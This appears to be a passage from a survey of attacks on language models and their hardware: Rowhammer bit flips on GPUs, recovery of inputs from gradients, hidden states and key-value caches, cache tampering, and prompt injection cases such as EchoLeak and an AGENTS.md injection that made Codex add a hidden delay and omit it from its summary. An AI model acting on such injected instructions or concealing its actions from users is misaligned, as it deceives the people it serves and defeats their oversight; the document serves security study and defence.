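*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, August 2026) produced about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on the A6000 with error correction off, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. That is about one bit in 75,000 instead of one in 540 million. Earlier attacks on graphics cards had opened the decoy rows about as often as the row that did the damage. The researchers found a way to open the damaging row about 6.6 times as often, partly because the A6000's generation of cards does its protective refreshes less frequently than people had assumed.

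They then switched error correction on and attacked four of the A6000's memory banks. They caused 94 errors that the card detected but could not correct, and one triple bit flip that it corrected wrongly without reporting an error. Each detected error stops every program on the card until someone resets the card, and the attack caused about one an hour.

The triple flip gave the researchers root access with the IOMMU on. They could also use detected errors, because the card kept running for about ten milliseconds after each one, long enough to take control of the host computer if the IOMMU was off. Finding suitable cells took about four days, and the attack then took less than two minutes.

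Lin and colleagues show that they got root access with error correction turned on for one workstation card, the A6000, as The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) correctly reports. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* states that they did so on four cards, but the other three, the A4000, A4500 and A5000, belonged to a cloud provider that did not let customers turn on error correction. With error correction off, the researchers counted 387 double flips and two triple flips across the four cards that were close enough together to defeat it. The A5000 had 306 of the double flips and both triple flips, so it would probably be easier to attack than the A6000.

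GPUThor did not include an attack on a model's weights. Corrupting a chosen weight directly would be difficult with error correction on, since the researchers found only one silent error in four banks. An attacker would more plausibly take over the page tables and then rewrite the weights.

### Which cards are affected

The Toronto group also tested cards with other kinds of memory. GDDR is the usual memory for graphics cards, and HBM is the stacked memory in many data-centre cards.

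| Memory | Cards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 | A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | Flips on all four |
| GDDR6 | RTX 3080 (laptop), A10, L4, L40, RTX Ada workstation cards | No flips |
| GDDR6X | RTX 4090 | No flips |
| HBM2 and HBM2e | A30, A100 | No flips |
| HBM3, HBM3e and GDDR7 | H100, B100, RTX 5090 | Not tested |

The negative results are weak evidence of safety. Lin and colleagues tried GPUThor on one gigabyte of memory in each of the unaffected cards, and tested the A100 only with the much weaker GPUHammer. These cards may be better protected, or may need a different pattern of reads to flip bits. Cards with HBM3 or GDDR7 have extra error correction inside the memory chips, which would hide single flips but could still fail if several bits flip at once.

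There are no publicly known uses of these attacks outside laboratories. In *GPUThor*, an article for the security company Kaspersky, Root (2026) calls attacks of this type largely theoretical, but overlooks the root access that the paper demonstrated. The Next Web reported that the researchers would release their code on November 15, 2026, which would make the attack easier to reproduce.

### Steering a language model with a few flips

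Most of the attacks above make a model useless, which its owner would soon notice. Others try to change its behaviour in a particular way. *TFL* (2026) proposes one such attack and reviews earlier work on language models. In SBFA, a single flip severely damaged models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. SilentStriker makes a model give wrong answers in fluent language, so the damage is harder to notice. PrisonBreak bypasses a model's safety training with fewer than 25 flips, after which the model produces harmful content.

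The output layer suits a targeted flip because each weight there affects only one score. In the small network, the weight of 2 that links h2 to zB is stored with only its top exponent bit on. Turning that bit off makes the weight zero, and zB becomes −h1. Score B can then never exceed score A, so one flip removes B as an answer. In a language model, each row of the output matrix likewise affects the logit of a single token, while a flip in an earlier layer can affect every token.

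An attacker can also use one search for several models, because developers often build vision-language models on a public language model. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) chose damaging bits in language models and flipped the same bits in vision-language models built on them. Accuracy fell to half its original level or less in the configurations tested. An attacker would still need each chosen bit to be stored in a weak memory cell.

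For the same reason, the number of flips an attack needs is a poor guide to how practical it is. Making 25 chosen flips would be close to hopeless on a card with eight known weak cells. It is more realistic on a card with tens of thousands, although each cell must still flip in the right direction and line up with the right bit. Some work has gone beyond simulation. The GPUBreach paper lists jailbreaking a language model among the things researchers had already done with Rowhammer on a GPU.

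### Finding and repairing flips

Software can detect changed weights by comparing their checksum with one computed before the attack. In the small network, the four first-layer weights add up to 1 − 1 + 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 before the attack and 32,769 after the flip to 32,768. The software can then reload the weights from a trusted file. If reloading would take too long, it can set the damaged weight to zero, which often does less harm than leaving a huge value. With that weight at zero, the input (1.0, 0.5) gives scores of 1.5 and 0.5, so the network answers A again, with a probability of 0.73.

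A plain sum of the weights misses two changes that cancel out, so a careful defender would use a cryptographic code with a secret key. The software also has to repeat the check while the model runs, and the model may give wrong answers between checks. Checking the weights does not protect against the altered cuBLAS instruction in GPUBreach, so the defender would also have to check the program code and page tables.

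Other defences change the network. The GPUHammer paper mentions networks that can answer before the last layer. It also mentions "honeypot" neurons, which developers add to attract an attacker's search and then monitor closely.

Operators can also monitor the card's count of corrected errors, since a sudden rise could reveal an attack in progress. In GPUThor's tests, however, the counter became unreliable after a few thousand errors and then mostly stopped rising. The Next Web reports that NVIDIA now recommends this kind of monitoring, along with using error correction and the IOMMU together and restricting untrusted programs. Giving each customer a separate card would prevent one customer from flipping bits in another's weights, but it costs more. It also would not stop a malicious program that a customer runs on their own card from taking over the computer.

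A more complete solution needs different hardware. Stronger codes could repair several wrong bits at once, but would use more memory and slow the card down further. Memory chips could also count how often programs open each row and refresh the neighbouring rows before any bit changes. Lin and colleagues recommend these counters, which are already part of the standard for DDR5, a newer type of main memory.

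## Reading and altering internal values while a model computes, from 2019

A network's weights are the same for every user, but its hidden values depend on the input and can reveal what someone typed or photographed. If the whole network runs on one well-protected machine, outsiders never see these values. But many systems send them elsewhere or keep them in shared memory.

In split inference, a phone runs the first few layers and sends the resulting hidden values to a server, which runs the rest. Hospitals that train a model together can exchange gradients instead of patients' records. Search systems store documents as embeddings, vectors that represent a text's meaning. The servers behind chatbots store key-value caches, and may move them between machines or reuse them for several customers. Engineers often assumed these values were safe to share as long as the original data stayed private.

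### Training images recovered from gradients

*Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) showed that this assumption was wrong for gradients. For example, suppose a participant uses the small network with two inputs and two hidden units to compute a gradient from the private input (1.0, 0.5), with A as the correct answer. The error that reaches the first hidden unit is about −1.13, which is also the slope for that unit's bias. The slopes for its two weights are this error times each input, or about −1.13 and −0.57. Anyone who has the gradient can divide these two slopes by the slope for the bias to recover the private input, 1.0 and 0.5.

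The gradient also reveals the label, because only the correct answer's score can have a negative error (here −0.38 for A). Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020) used this kind of reasoning in *iDLG* to extract labels with certainty from any network trained with the usual loss.

The division does not work for convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at many places in an image, so Zhu and colleagues used a more general method. The attacker starts with a random image and label, computes the gradient ∇W′ they would produce, and adjusts them to minimise its distance from the real gradient ∇W:

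‖∇W′ − ∇W‖²

Participants in joint training already have the model's weights, so anyone who receives another participant's gradient can try to recover the training data behind it. On four sets of small images, including faces and house numbers, the recovered images were almost identical to the originals. The method also recovered sentences from the gradients of BERT, a language model, with a few wrong words.

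The test conditions favoured the attacker. The researchers replaced ReLU with a smooth function, because the method needs second derivatives, and they attacked networks with untrained weights. Recovering the examples took longer when the gradient was averaged over several of them. Later attacks concentrated on text. LAMP (2022), for example, combines gradient matching with a language model's estimate of which sentences are likely.

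Adding enough noise to the gradients stopped the attack by Zhu and colleagues, but cut an image classifier's accuracy from 76.3% to 45.3%. Noise with a tenth of the variance lowered accuracy by only three points, but the images the attack recovered were still recognisable. Setting more than 20% of the gradient values to zero worked better, although an attacker who knew about this might compare only the values that remained.

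### Inputs rebuilt from hidden values

If a phone runs the hidden layer of the small network and sends the result, (0.5, 1.0), to a server that knows the weights, the server can recover the original input by solving x1 − x2 = 0.5 and 0.5·x1 + x2 = 1.0. The only solution is (1.0, 0.5). ReLU sometimes prevents this, because different inputs can produce the same hidden state when a unit is zero.

The first systematic study of attacks on split inference also dates from 2019. *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024), a survey, describes the study's three versions of the attack. An attacker who knows the phone's layers searches for an input that produces the observed values. One who can only query those layers collects pairs of inputs and hidden values, then trains a second network to recover the inputs from the hidden values. An attacker who neither knows the layers nor can query them first builds an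 approximate copy of them.

Phones usually run only a few layers, and *How Breakable Is Privacy* (2025) explains that early layers keep more of the input than later ones. Running more layers on the phone might therefore protect the input better, but would use more computing power. In language models, even deep layers may offer little protection. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) attacked six language models, using prompts that included long medical and coding questions. One of its attacks treats hidden states as an encoded language and trains a translation model to turn them back into text.

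People can also pool their computers to run a model too large for any one computer. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (2025) simulated this with up to five participants. With five, the last participant had to work back through 80% of the layers to recover the prompt. The paper predicts that recovery would not be much harder with ten participants.

Text is harder to recover from an embedding because an embedding usually compresses a whole text into one vector. Vec2Text, an attack from 2023, trains a model to guess the text, compare the guess's embedding with the stolen one, and correct the guess repeatedly. Such methods usually need a specially trained model and may recover the text only approximately.

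### The proof that prompts have distinct hidden states

In October 2025, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that a language model almost surely gives every prompt its own hidden state. If r(s; θ) is the final hidden state at the last token of prompt s, in a model with weights θ, then

s ≠ s′ implies r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

"Almost surely" is a technical term meaning that the exceptions have probability zero. An injective function never gives two different inputs the same output.

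The proof treats the squared distance between the hidden states of two prompts as a function of the weights. If every part of the model is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, then so is this function. It must therefore be zero either everywhere or only on a set of weights with no volume, much as a curve drawn on paper has no area. For any two prompts, the researchers can construct weights that give different hidden states, so the function is not zero everywhere. Random starting weights therefore give the two prompts different hidden states with probability one. This remains true after a finite number of ordinary training steps, because those steps never squeeze a region with volume into one without.

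The theorem assumes a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU because of its sharp bend at zero. It also excludes quantised models and assumes exact arithmetic, whereas computers round their results. Someone could deliberately create a collision by giving two tokens the same embedding.

Nikolaou and colleagues compared the hidden states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two the same. For Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance in the last layer was 0.62, far above the 0.000001 threshold for a collision, meaning two states counted as identical. They then took the ten prompts with the closest hidden states and added every possible next token to each. This gave more than 343 billion pairs in each of two small models, with no collisions. They also found none after compressing the weights to 4 or 8 bits.

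The SipIt algorithm recovers a prompt from a model's hidden states. The hidden state at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the attacker can try possible first tokens until one reproduces the first hidden state, keep it, and move on to the second. Gradients suggest which tokens to try first. SipIt recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds each. Trying tokens in random order took more than an hour. On a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B, recovering ten tokens took about nine minutes.

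SipIt needs the hidden states at every position although, by the theorem, the last one alone identifies the prompt. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the step-by-step search for a 20-token prompt takes at most about a million tries. An attacker with only the last hidden state could not confirm the tokens one by one and would face about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts. The researchers leave an efficient method for this case to future work. They conclude that companies should protect stored hidden states under the same data-protection rules as prompts.

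### A slower test of the same idea

In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (July 2026), Słowikowski and Majewski let the guess for each token move freely through the space of embeddings. They replaced it with a real token only at the end, after testing the nearest candidates. SipIt, by contrast, tests a real token at every step.

With up to 1,000 steps and 2,000 candidates per token, they recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly. Doubling the steps and testing up to 10,000 candidates raised this to 97.5%. On a shared set of 100 prompts, the first setting recovered 73% at 17.8 seconds per token, and the second recovered 96% at 30.6 seconds per token. SipIt recovered all 100 at 0.65 seconds per token.

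Most errors in the recovered prompts involved commas and common words such as "the" and "of", whose embeddings lie close together. Names, technical terms and digits were easier to recover, so a prompt with a few errors could still expose the most sensitive details. The attacker can also tell when a recovery has failed, because a wrong token leaves a large mismatch with the stolen hidden states.

Słowikowski and Majewski tested only GPT-2 Small, and both methods require the model's weights. Within those limits, recovery takes so little compute that it is a real risk for any service that sends or stores a full set of hidden states from an open-weight model.

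### Reading the key-value cache

A key-value cache has entries for every token, so it suits this kind of search. Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow in the Cache*, consider a provider or cloud company that can read the cache and has the model's weights. They point out that services usually encrypt messages between the user and the server but leave the cache unencrypted, even when moving it between machines.

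The simplest attack reverses the multiplication that produced the keys. It worked almost perfectly on the first layer of the original LLaMA-7B. It failed on Llama 3.1 8B because each layer's key has only 1,024 numbers, which gives too few equations to solve for the 4,096 numbers in the hidden state it comes from.

The "collision" attack avoids this problem. Like SipIt, it tries one token at a time on a local copy of the model and looks for a matching cache entry. The table gives results for its strongest version, in which the attacker first studied how closely correct and incorrect tokens match. The score measures similarity in meaning, and 1 is a perfect match.

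| Model that produced the cache | Attacker's copy | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | The same model | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| A fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B | The original Llama 3.1 8B | 0.894 | 0.258 | 0.762 |
| Llama 2 7B | LLaMA-7B | 0.075 | 0.062 | 0.060 |

This attack needs only one layer of the cache, but the attacker's copy has to be closely related to the target. A third method loads the whole stolen cache into the model and asks it to repeat the previous content. This method scored only 0.58 on average, but it needs no search and can work even if the server has deleted some cache entries.

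### Timing a shared cache

An attacker who cannot read the cache may still learn about its contents from how quickly the server replies. When a new request starts with the same tokens as an earlier one, many servers reuse the stored keys and values, so the answer begins sooner. If the server shares its cache between customers, an attacker can send guesses at another customer's prompt and watch for a fast reply. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) traces three such attacks to servers looking up stored entries by their tokens alone, without checking who sent them. In another variant, the server prioritizes requests that match more of the cache, so the order of the replies shows which guess was right.

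Luo and colleagues doubt that timing attacks are practical. Common software stores the cache in blocks of 16 tokens, so an attacker must guess a whole block to get a fast reply. With 100,000 possible tokens, a block has up to 10⁸⁰ combinations. The objection is strong for unknown text but weaker for a standard form missing only a name or a diagnosis. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (2026) studies another obstacle, which is that competing requests on busy servers make the timing unreliable.

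Some leaks of this kind remain even when a model runs at home. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes an attack in which another program on the same computer monitors the processor's cache. The pattern of look-ups in the embedding table reveals the tokens, and the timing of the model's output reveals their order.

### Changing what the model remembers

Altering a cached key changes how much attention a token gets, and altering a value changes what the token contributes. Suppose the current token's query gives products of 2 and 0 with the keys of two earlier tokens, whose values are 1 and −1. Softmax turns the products into weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and the output is 0.76. Replacing the first key with zeros makes the weights equal and the output 0. Changing only the first value to −1 instead makes the output −1.

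In *Can Transformer Memory Be Corrupted?* (2025), Hossain, Saha and colleagues added noise to cached keys, erased them or rotated them. Their main tests used GPT-2 Medium and Llama 2 7B. Strong corruption reduced the score on SQuAD, a test in which the model finds answers in a passage, from 77.4 to 7.2. Sentiment classification lost over 23% of its accuracy. Mild corruption did not change agents' success rates. They also tested three defences, but the test cannot show whether the defences work because it used only corruption so mild that accuracy was 60% even without a defence.

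Noise mostly makes a model's output worse, but replacing cache entries with coherent ones from another text can change the topic. Ganesh, Iyer and Ananthan (2025), in *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*, asked four Qwen 3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, to explain espresso. Partway through the answer, they overwrote recent cache entries with entries from a text about the life of a star. The topic changed in 64 of 324 configurations, all of which overwrote entries in every layer. In one series of tests on an 8-billion-parameter model, replacing 25% of the entries changed the topic after about 800 more tokens, and replacing 75% changed it immediately. Replacing 50% made the model repeat itself until it reached the length limit. The answer produced with 75% replaced still ended with a table about coffee, perhaps because the untouched entries contained a plan for one. The study used only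 one pair of topics, so its success rate may not apply to others.

In *CacheTrap*, Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues (2025) flipped a single bit in a cached value for the last token of the prompt. They searched for influential positions in a public model, then targeted the same positions in versions fine-tuned for other tasks, whose weights they treated as secret. In five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the flip produced the attacker's chosen answer at least 97% of the time. These were multiple-choice and classification tasks, where the attacker only has to favour one of a few answers, so the result does not show that one bit can control a long reply.

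### Whether the attacker already controls the machine

An attacker who can write to a running model's memory could often do something simpler, such as change the prompt or the answer. Hossain and colleagues concede that a well-isolated system may not give anyone this access, and claim only to have found a weakness that matters if an attacker gets it. Ganesh and colleagues note that an attacker might reach the cache without controlling the model when a system saves the cache for later use or sends it between a protected processor and an unprotected accelerator.

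Al Nahian and colleagues reply that Rowhammer requires only a program on the same graphics card. They report a complete attack on an RTX A6000, where a bit flip took 23 to 32 milliseconds and the model took about 226 milliseconds to process the prompt. They also cite GPUBreach, which weakens their case because an attacker with that much access could replace the program code instead. Attacking the cache still leaves little evidence, since the altered value is temporary and the weights never change.

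The objection applies less to two attacks from 2026. *HijackKV* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) requires only ordinary queries. Reusing a cache is safe when two requests start with exactly the same text, because the keys and values for that text are then identical. Some newer systems also reuse a passage's entries when different text comes before it, although those entries depend on the earlier text. An attacker can therefore submit a popular document after specially designed text, which influences the entries the server stores for the document. When another user asks about the same document, the model may give the attacker's answer, even though the user's request contains nothing suspicious.

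This worked in 94% of cases on average. These systems often recompute some entries to keep answers accurate, but in tests on three 8-billion-parameter models, the attack still succeeded 75 to 100% of the time when 10% of entries were recomputed. The attack fails if the server does not share passages between users, or if it reuses them only after identical text.

In *BlockJack*, Wang, Boy and colleagues (2026) attack the table that records which cache blocks belong to which request. Changing one entry can make the model read another customer's block. The attacker may then receive the victim's private text if the entry belongs to the attacker's request, or influence the victim's answer if it belongs to the victim's. In 248 simulated medical conversations, between 5.2% and 41.1% of the altered answers, depending on the model and the judge, recommended less urgent care while still seeming to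 fit the question. The researchers carried out both attacks with Rowhammer on vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, and its developers confirmed the vulnerability in September 2026. An attacker still has to share hardware with the victim and hit the right part of memory, but a small table has far fewer places where a flipped bit would be harmless than a cache or a set of weights does.

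### What protection costs

Encryption would stop someone from reading a stored cache, but the server has to decrypt the cache before using it. Luo and colleagues found that AES, a standard cipher, added a delay of about 3.0 seconds per gigabyte, nearly as long as the 3.4 seconds it took to compute that gigabyte from the prompt. They used unoptimised software, so a commercial system would probably be faster. Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on encrypted data, but they consider it far too slow.

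The researchers' own defence, KV-Cloak, multiplies the cache by secret matrices and shuffles the tokens within each block. It added about 0.015 seconds per gigabyte, left accuracy almost unchanged and reduced the success of all three of their attacks to chance level. Its security depends on keeping the matrices secret, and it does not yet work with models that use whole-number arithmetic.

Adding noise was much less successful. Even with a privacy parameter ε of 10⁸, far too large to guarantee meaningful privacy, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on a general knowledge test fell from 66.8% to 28.3%. At the same setting, the collision attack still recovered nearly all the text from a smaller Llama model.

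Trusted hardware keeps data in a protected area that even the machine's owner cannot read, but the cache's size makes it hard to keep there. At two bytes per number, Llama 3.1 8B's cache takes up about 13 gigabytes for a conversation of 100,000 tokens. Luo and colleagues explain that fast systems therefore deliberately move the cache outside the protected area, which gives the cloud company the access that their attacks require.

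Giving each customer a separate cache prevents timing attacks between customers, but the server must then recompute text that many of them share. *Governing the KV Cache* proposes adding a secret value for each user to the cache look-up, and reports that customers can still share common text if this value is placed carefully. The secret value does not protect against someone who can read the memory directly.

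Error-correcting memory can repair the single bit flip that CacheTrap needs, but it reduces memory bandwidth on the A6000 by up to 12%, and stronger Rowhammer attacks have defeated it. Against BlockJack, the developers of vLLM and Sonar, a related program, proposed patches that check whether each block really belongs to the request. Wang and colleagues found the patches effective, but the extra checks add work while the model is answering.

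## Instructions hidden in content: prompt injection from 2022

In prompt injection, a language model treats an attacker's text as an instruction. The attacker often only has to write a web page or an email that the model will read. This doesn't require access to the weights, the hidden states or the hardware, whereas in BlockJack the attacker had to flip a bit in the right table to make a model read the wrong text.

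Prompt injection became widely known in September 2022. Developers were building simple applications on OpenAI's GPT-3 by putting a fixed instruction in front of whatever the user typed, and users found they could override that instruction by typing their own. The programmer Simon Willison named the attack after SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a web form. Later that year, Perez and Ribeiro described two aims an attacker might have in *Ignore Previous Prompt*. The attacker might want to give the model a different task or make it reveal the developer's hidden instructions.

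### One sequence for rules, requests and documents

A chatbot's rules, the user's request and any web page the software fetches reach the model as one sequence of tokens. The network has no separate input for rules, and every layer applies the same weights to every token.

Developers add special marker tokens to show where each part of the input begins and who wrote it, and the software can keep text in a web page from being encoded as a real marker. But inside the network, a marker is a vector like any other token. Training teaches the model to give more authority to text that follows certain markers, but the architecture doesn't guarantee that it will.

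Suppose the model is choosing its next step, and the current token's query gives a product of 3 with the key of a token in the company's rules and 2 with the key of a token in a web page. Considering only these two tokens, softmax gives them attention weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The page's author cannot change the rules but can reword the page. If the new wording raises the second product to 4, the weights become 0.27 and 0.73. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so the page always has some influence. The software could block attention to the page, but then the model could not read it. A real model does many such calculations in every block, and a high attention weight does not by itself mean that the model will follow instructions in the text.

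Programmers reliably solved a similar problem in databases by having programs send commands and user data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. Language models have no equivalent, because answering a question about a document requires the model to process both together.

### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types malicious instructions into the model's ordinary input. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts them in outside content, such as a document, an email or the result of a tool, which the application later adds to the model's context. *Not What You've Signed Up For* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) described the indirect form and demonstrated it on applications including Microsoft's Bing Chat. An attacker using this form doesn't have to be the user, and one web page can affect everyone whose assistant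 reads it.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking, which usually means getting a model to violate its safety policies. The two overlap, but an injected instruction may call for something that no policy forbids, such as forwarding an email. The harm from an injection depends mostly on what the application lets the model do. A chatbot without tools can only write something it shouldn't, while an agent can send, delete or run things.

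Indirect injection also gives the model a harder task than a jailbreak does, as He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PIPETTE*. A model can refuse a harmful request from its user. But if an email contains both a planted sentence and the user's flight details, refusing stops the attack but fails the user. The model has to ignore the planted sentence and still use the rest of the email.

### From a web page to a calendar

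Suppose someone asks an assistant to look up a museum's Saturday opening time and put a visit in their calendar. The museum's web page contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for AI assistants to add the gift shop's Sunday sale too.

| Step | What happens | What could stop the planted request |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The model asks for the page, and the software downloads it | A list of approved sites |
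| Entry into the context | The software strips out the layout and adds the text to the sequence, where the white sentence becomes ordinary tokens | A program that removes text people cannot see, or a filter that looks for instructions |
| Proposal | The model writes two tool calls, which are structured requests for the software to do something: one for the visit and one for the sale | Training that teaches the model to ignore instructions in retrieved content |
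| Check | The software reads the tool calls and decides whether to carry them out | A limit of one new entry for this request, or a question to the user |
| Action | The calendar program adds both entries | An account that can only save drafts; a log and an undo button would allow repair afterwards |

The model only writes text, and ordinary software makes any change to the calendar. A programmer can therefore write exact rules for the last two steps and test them. Filters and training, by contrast, rely on statistical judgements about language, which are sometimes wrong. The list of approved sites is also an exact rule, but it would not help if the museum let visitors post comments on its page.

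### More places to plant text

Many companies connect a language model to a store of documents, an arrangement called retrieval-augmented generation. The software turns the user's question into an embedding, finds the stored passages with the most similar embeddings and adds them to the context. An attacker's document must therefore resemble the questions that people are likely to ask, or the software won't retrieve it. The document doesn't have to contain an instruction, since an attack called PoisonedRAG steers a model's answers by adding misleading passages to the document store.

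Long-term memory can make an injection last. Some assistants save notes about their users and add them to later conversations. If a sentence planted in a page gets the assistant to save a false note, the note will keep appearing after the page is gone.

Agents also read a description of each tool they can use. The tool's maker writes this description, and it enters the context before the model calls the tool, so a malicious tool can influence the model without running. One attack, ToolTweak, manipulates which tool an agent chooses.

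Models that process images can read the words in them, so a sign in front of a camera can carry an instruction too. The sign can be legible to people, unlike the small pixel changes of an adversarial example. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) tested coding agents whose actions have effects in the physical world. The agents followed instructions planted in emails, suppliers' updates and the output of device drivers, including some that contradicted the scene in front of them. Indirect injection succeeded in 81.8 to 90.9% of cases across five settings of OpenAI's GPT-6-series models. Those percentages match 9/11 and 10/11, so there may have been few cases.

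### Skills and repository files

An agent skill is a package of instructions, example code and scripts that an agent uses to do a task, such as editing presentations. Agents are meant to follow these instructions, unlike any they find on a web page. One public marketplace listed more than 631,000 skills and did not require a security review, according to Qu, Deng and colleagues in *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (2026). They hid harmful operations in the example code and configuration templates of skills, without telling the agent to do anything wrong. Coding agents tend to treat such examples as a reference, copy them into their own programs and run those programs.

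Qu and colleagues wrote 81 malicious skills and used a language model to expand them into 1,070. They tested these in eight combinations of model and agent software, including Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4. Between 11.6% and 33.5% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the combination. Openly worded malicious instructions never worked against the best-defended combination. The tests began with the skill already in the agent's context, so they don't measure how often a user would come across a malicious skill.

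The agent software's own restrictions protected some models much more than others. Removing them made one model run the harmful code 11.3 times as often but barely changed another's rate. A program that scanned the skills' files caught 90.7% of the attacks, but 2.5% got past both the scanner and the model's safety training. The developers of the agent software confirmed four security problems and fixed two.

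Coding agents also look for a file called AGENTS.md, in which a project's owners describe its conventions. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes how the company's security testers showed that an attacker could exploit this in OpenAI's Codex. They wrote a malicious software library and added it to a small test project. When the library detected that it was running inside Codex, it created an AGENTS.md file with new instructions. When the tester asked Codex to change the program's greeting, Codex left the greeting as it was and added a five-minute delay instead. It also used a comment to ask other AI systems not to mention the delay, and the automatic summary of the change omitted the delay.

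NVIDIA reported this to OpenAI on July 1, 2025. In August OpenAI concluded that the attack added little to the existing risk of a malicious library and planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment, because the library could already run code. But the injection still gave the attacker an advantage, because the harmful change came from the developer's own agent, with a description that matched what the developer had asked for.

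Teaching a model to ignore instructions in data cannot stop attacks through malicious AGENTS.md files and skills, since the agent is supposed to follow them. Their safety depends on who wrote them and whether anyone has changed them. NVIDIA recommends pinning every library to an exact version, restricting which configuration files an agent can change, and raising an alert when one changes unexpectedly.

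### When other software acts on the output

Applications often pass a model's answer to other software, such as a browser that displays it, a database that runs it as a query, or a command line that executes it. If the application doesn't check the answer first, an attacker who influences the model can also attack that software. OWASP, which publishes lists of common security flaws, calls this improper output handling. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) links it to two much older weaknesses. One is failing to mark special characters in output as plain text, which can let a browser run part of a message as a program. The other is rebuilding program objects from untrusted data.

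Displaying an image can leak information. When a model's answer contains a link to an image, the browser normally requests the image immediately from the address in the link. If an injected instruction makes the model include private text in that address, the server's owner receives the text without the user clicking anything.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, combined several of these steps. The attacker sent the victim an ordinary-looking email. When the victim later asked Copilot about a related subject, the retrieval system could add that email to the context along with the company's internal documents. The email's instructions then made Copilot put internal information into the address of an image, which the browser requested automatically. The researchers got around Microsoft's filter for injected instructions and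 its restrictions on outside links. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and reported that it had affected no customers.

Tenable's *The Trifecta* describes three similar flaws in Google's Gemini assistants, which Google has since fixed. An attacker could plant text in the logs that Gemini Cloud Assist read for administrators, or inject searches into the data that Gemini used to personalise its results. The third flaw let an attacker extract a user's saved information and location through Gemini's browsing tool. A fix that covers only images in a chat window would not stop this kind of leak, because the tool makes web requests itself.

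Sometimes a person, rather than the model, acts on the output. IT Brew's *In summary* (2025) reports that a researcher hid text in an email so that Gemini's summary of it included a false security alert. The model used no tools, but a reader might trust an alert in Google's summary more than one in a stranger's email.

Developers can prevent many of these attacks by treating a model's output like text from an unknown user. They can display it as plain text, block images from outside addresses and run generated code in an isolated environment. These restrictions remove some useful links and pictures from answers and prevent isolated code from reaching files or services that a legitimate task may need.

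### How often attacks work in 2026

The first benchmarks for indirect injection, published in 2024, used fixed attack texts. The best-known is AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in areas such as email and banking. By mid-2025 such attacks had largely stopped working on new leading models, but this was weak evidence that the models could resist attackers who revised their failed attempts. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*, using attacks that adapted to each one. For most of the defences, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero, and the adaptive attacks raised it to over 90%.

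According to Gray Swan's *Your AI agent can be compromised*, the security company ran a public competition in which 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, and in each of these the agent also hid the attack from its user. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government institutes, wrote the paper on the results. A persistent attacker needs only one success, and the 3% figure covers participants of very different skill.

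By autumn 2026, attacks collected in that competition worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. In November, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) showed that prompt injection was still a problem. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, attacked their own company's models and three open-weight ones.

Each of the 100 scenarios from Kurakin and colleagues gives an agent a task and some unrelated tools. In one, the agent books a tutoring session, and text planted in the booking system's reply is meant to make it record a person's blood pressure and heart rate. The attack counts as successful only if the agent calls the right tool with almost exactly the right details. Kurakin and colleagues chose mostly harmless goals because a model may refuse to help with theft even after treating planted text as an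 instruction. Harmful goals would therefore test both whether the model can tell planted text from instructions and whether it can recognise harm. Harmless actions can also add up to an attack, as when ransomware lists files, encrypts them and deletes the originals.

The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents in eight teams of two, which shared notes and their best attempts. Each agent could test 20 attempts on the target, so each scenario had at most 320 attempts. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which every attempt failed, first with a weaker model running the attack and then with a stronger one.

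| Model under attack | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash, 150 attempts | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, 150 attempts | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, up to 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3% | 1% | 1% |

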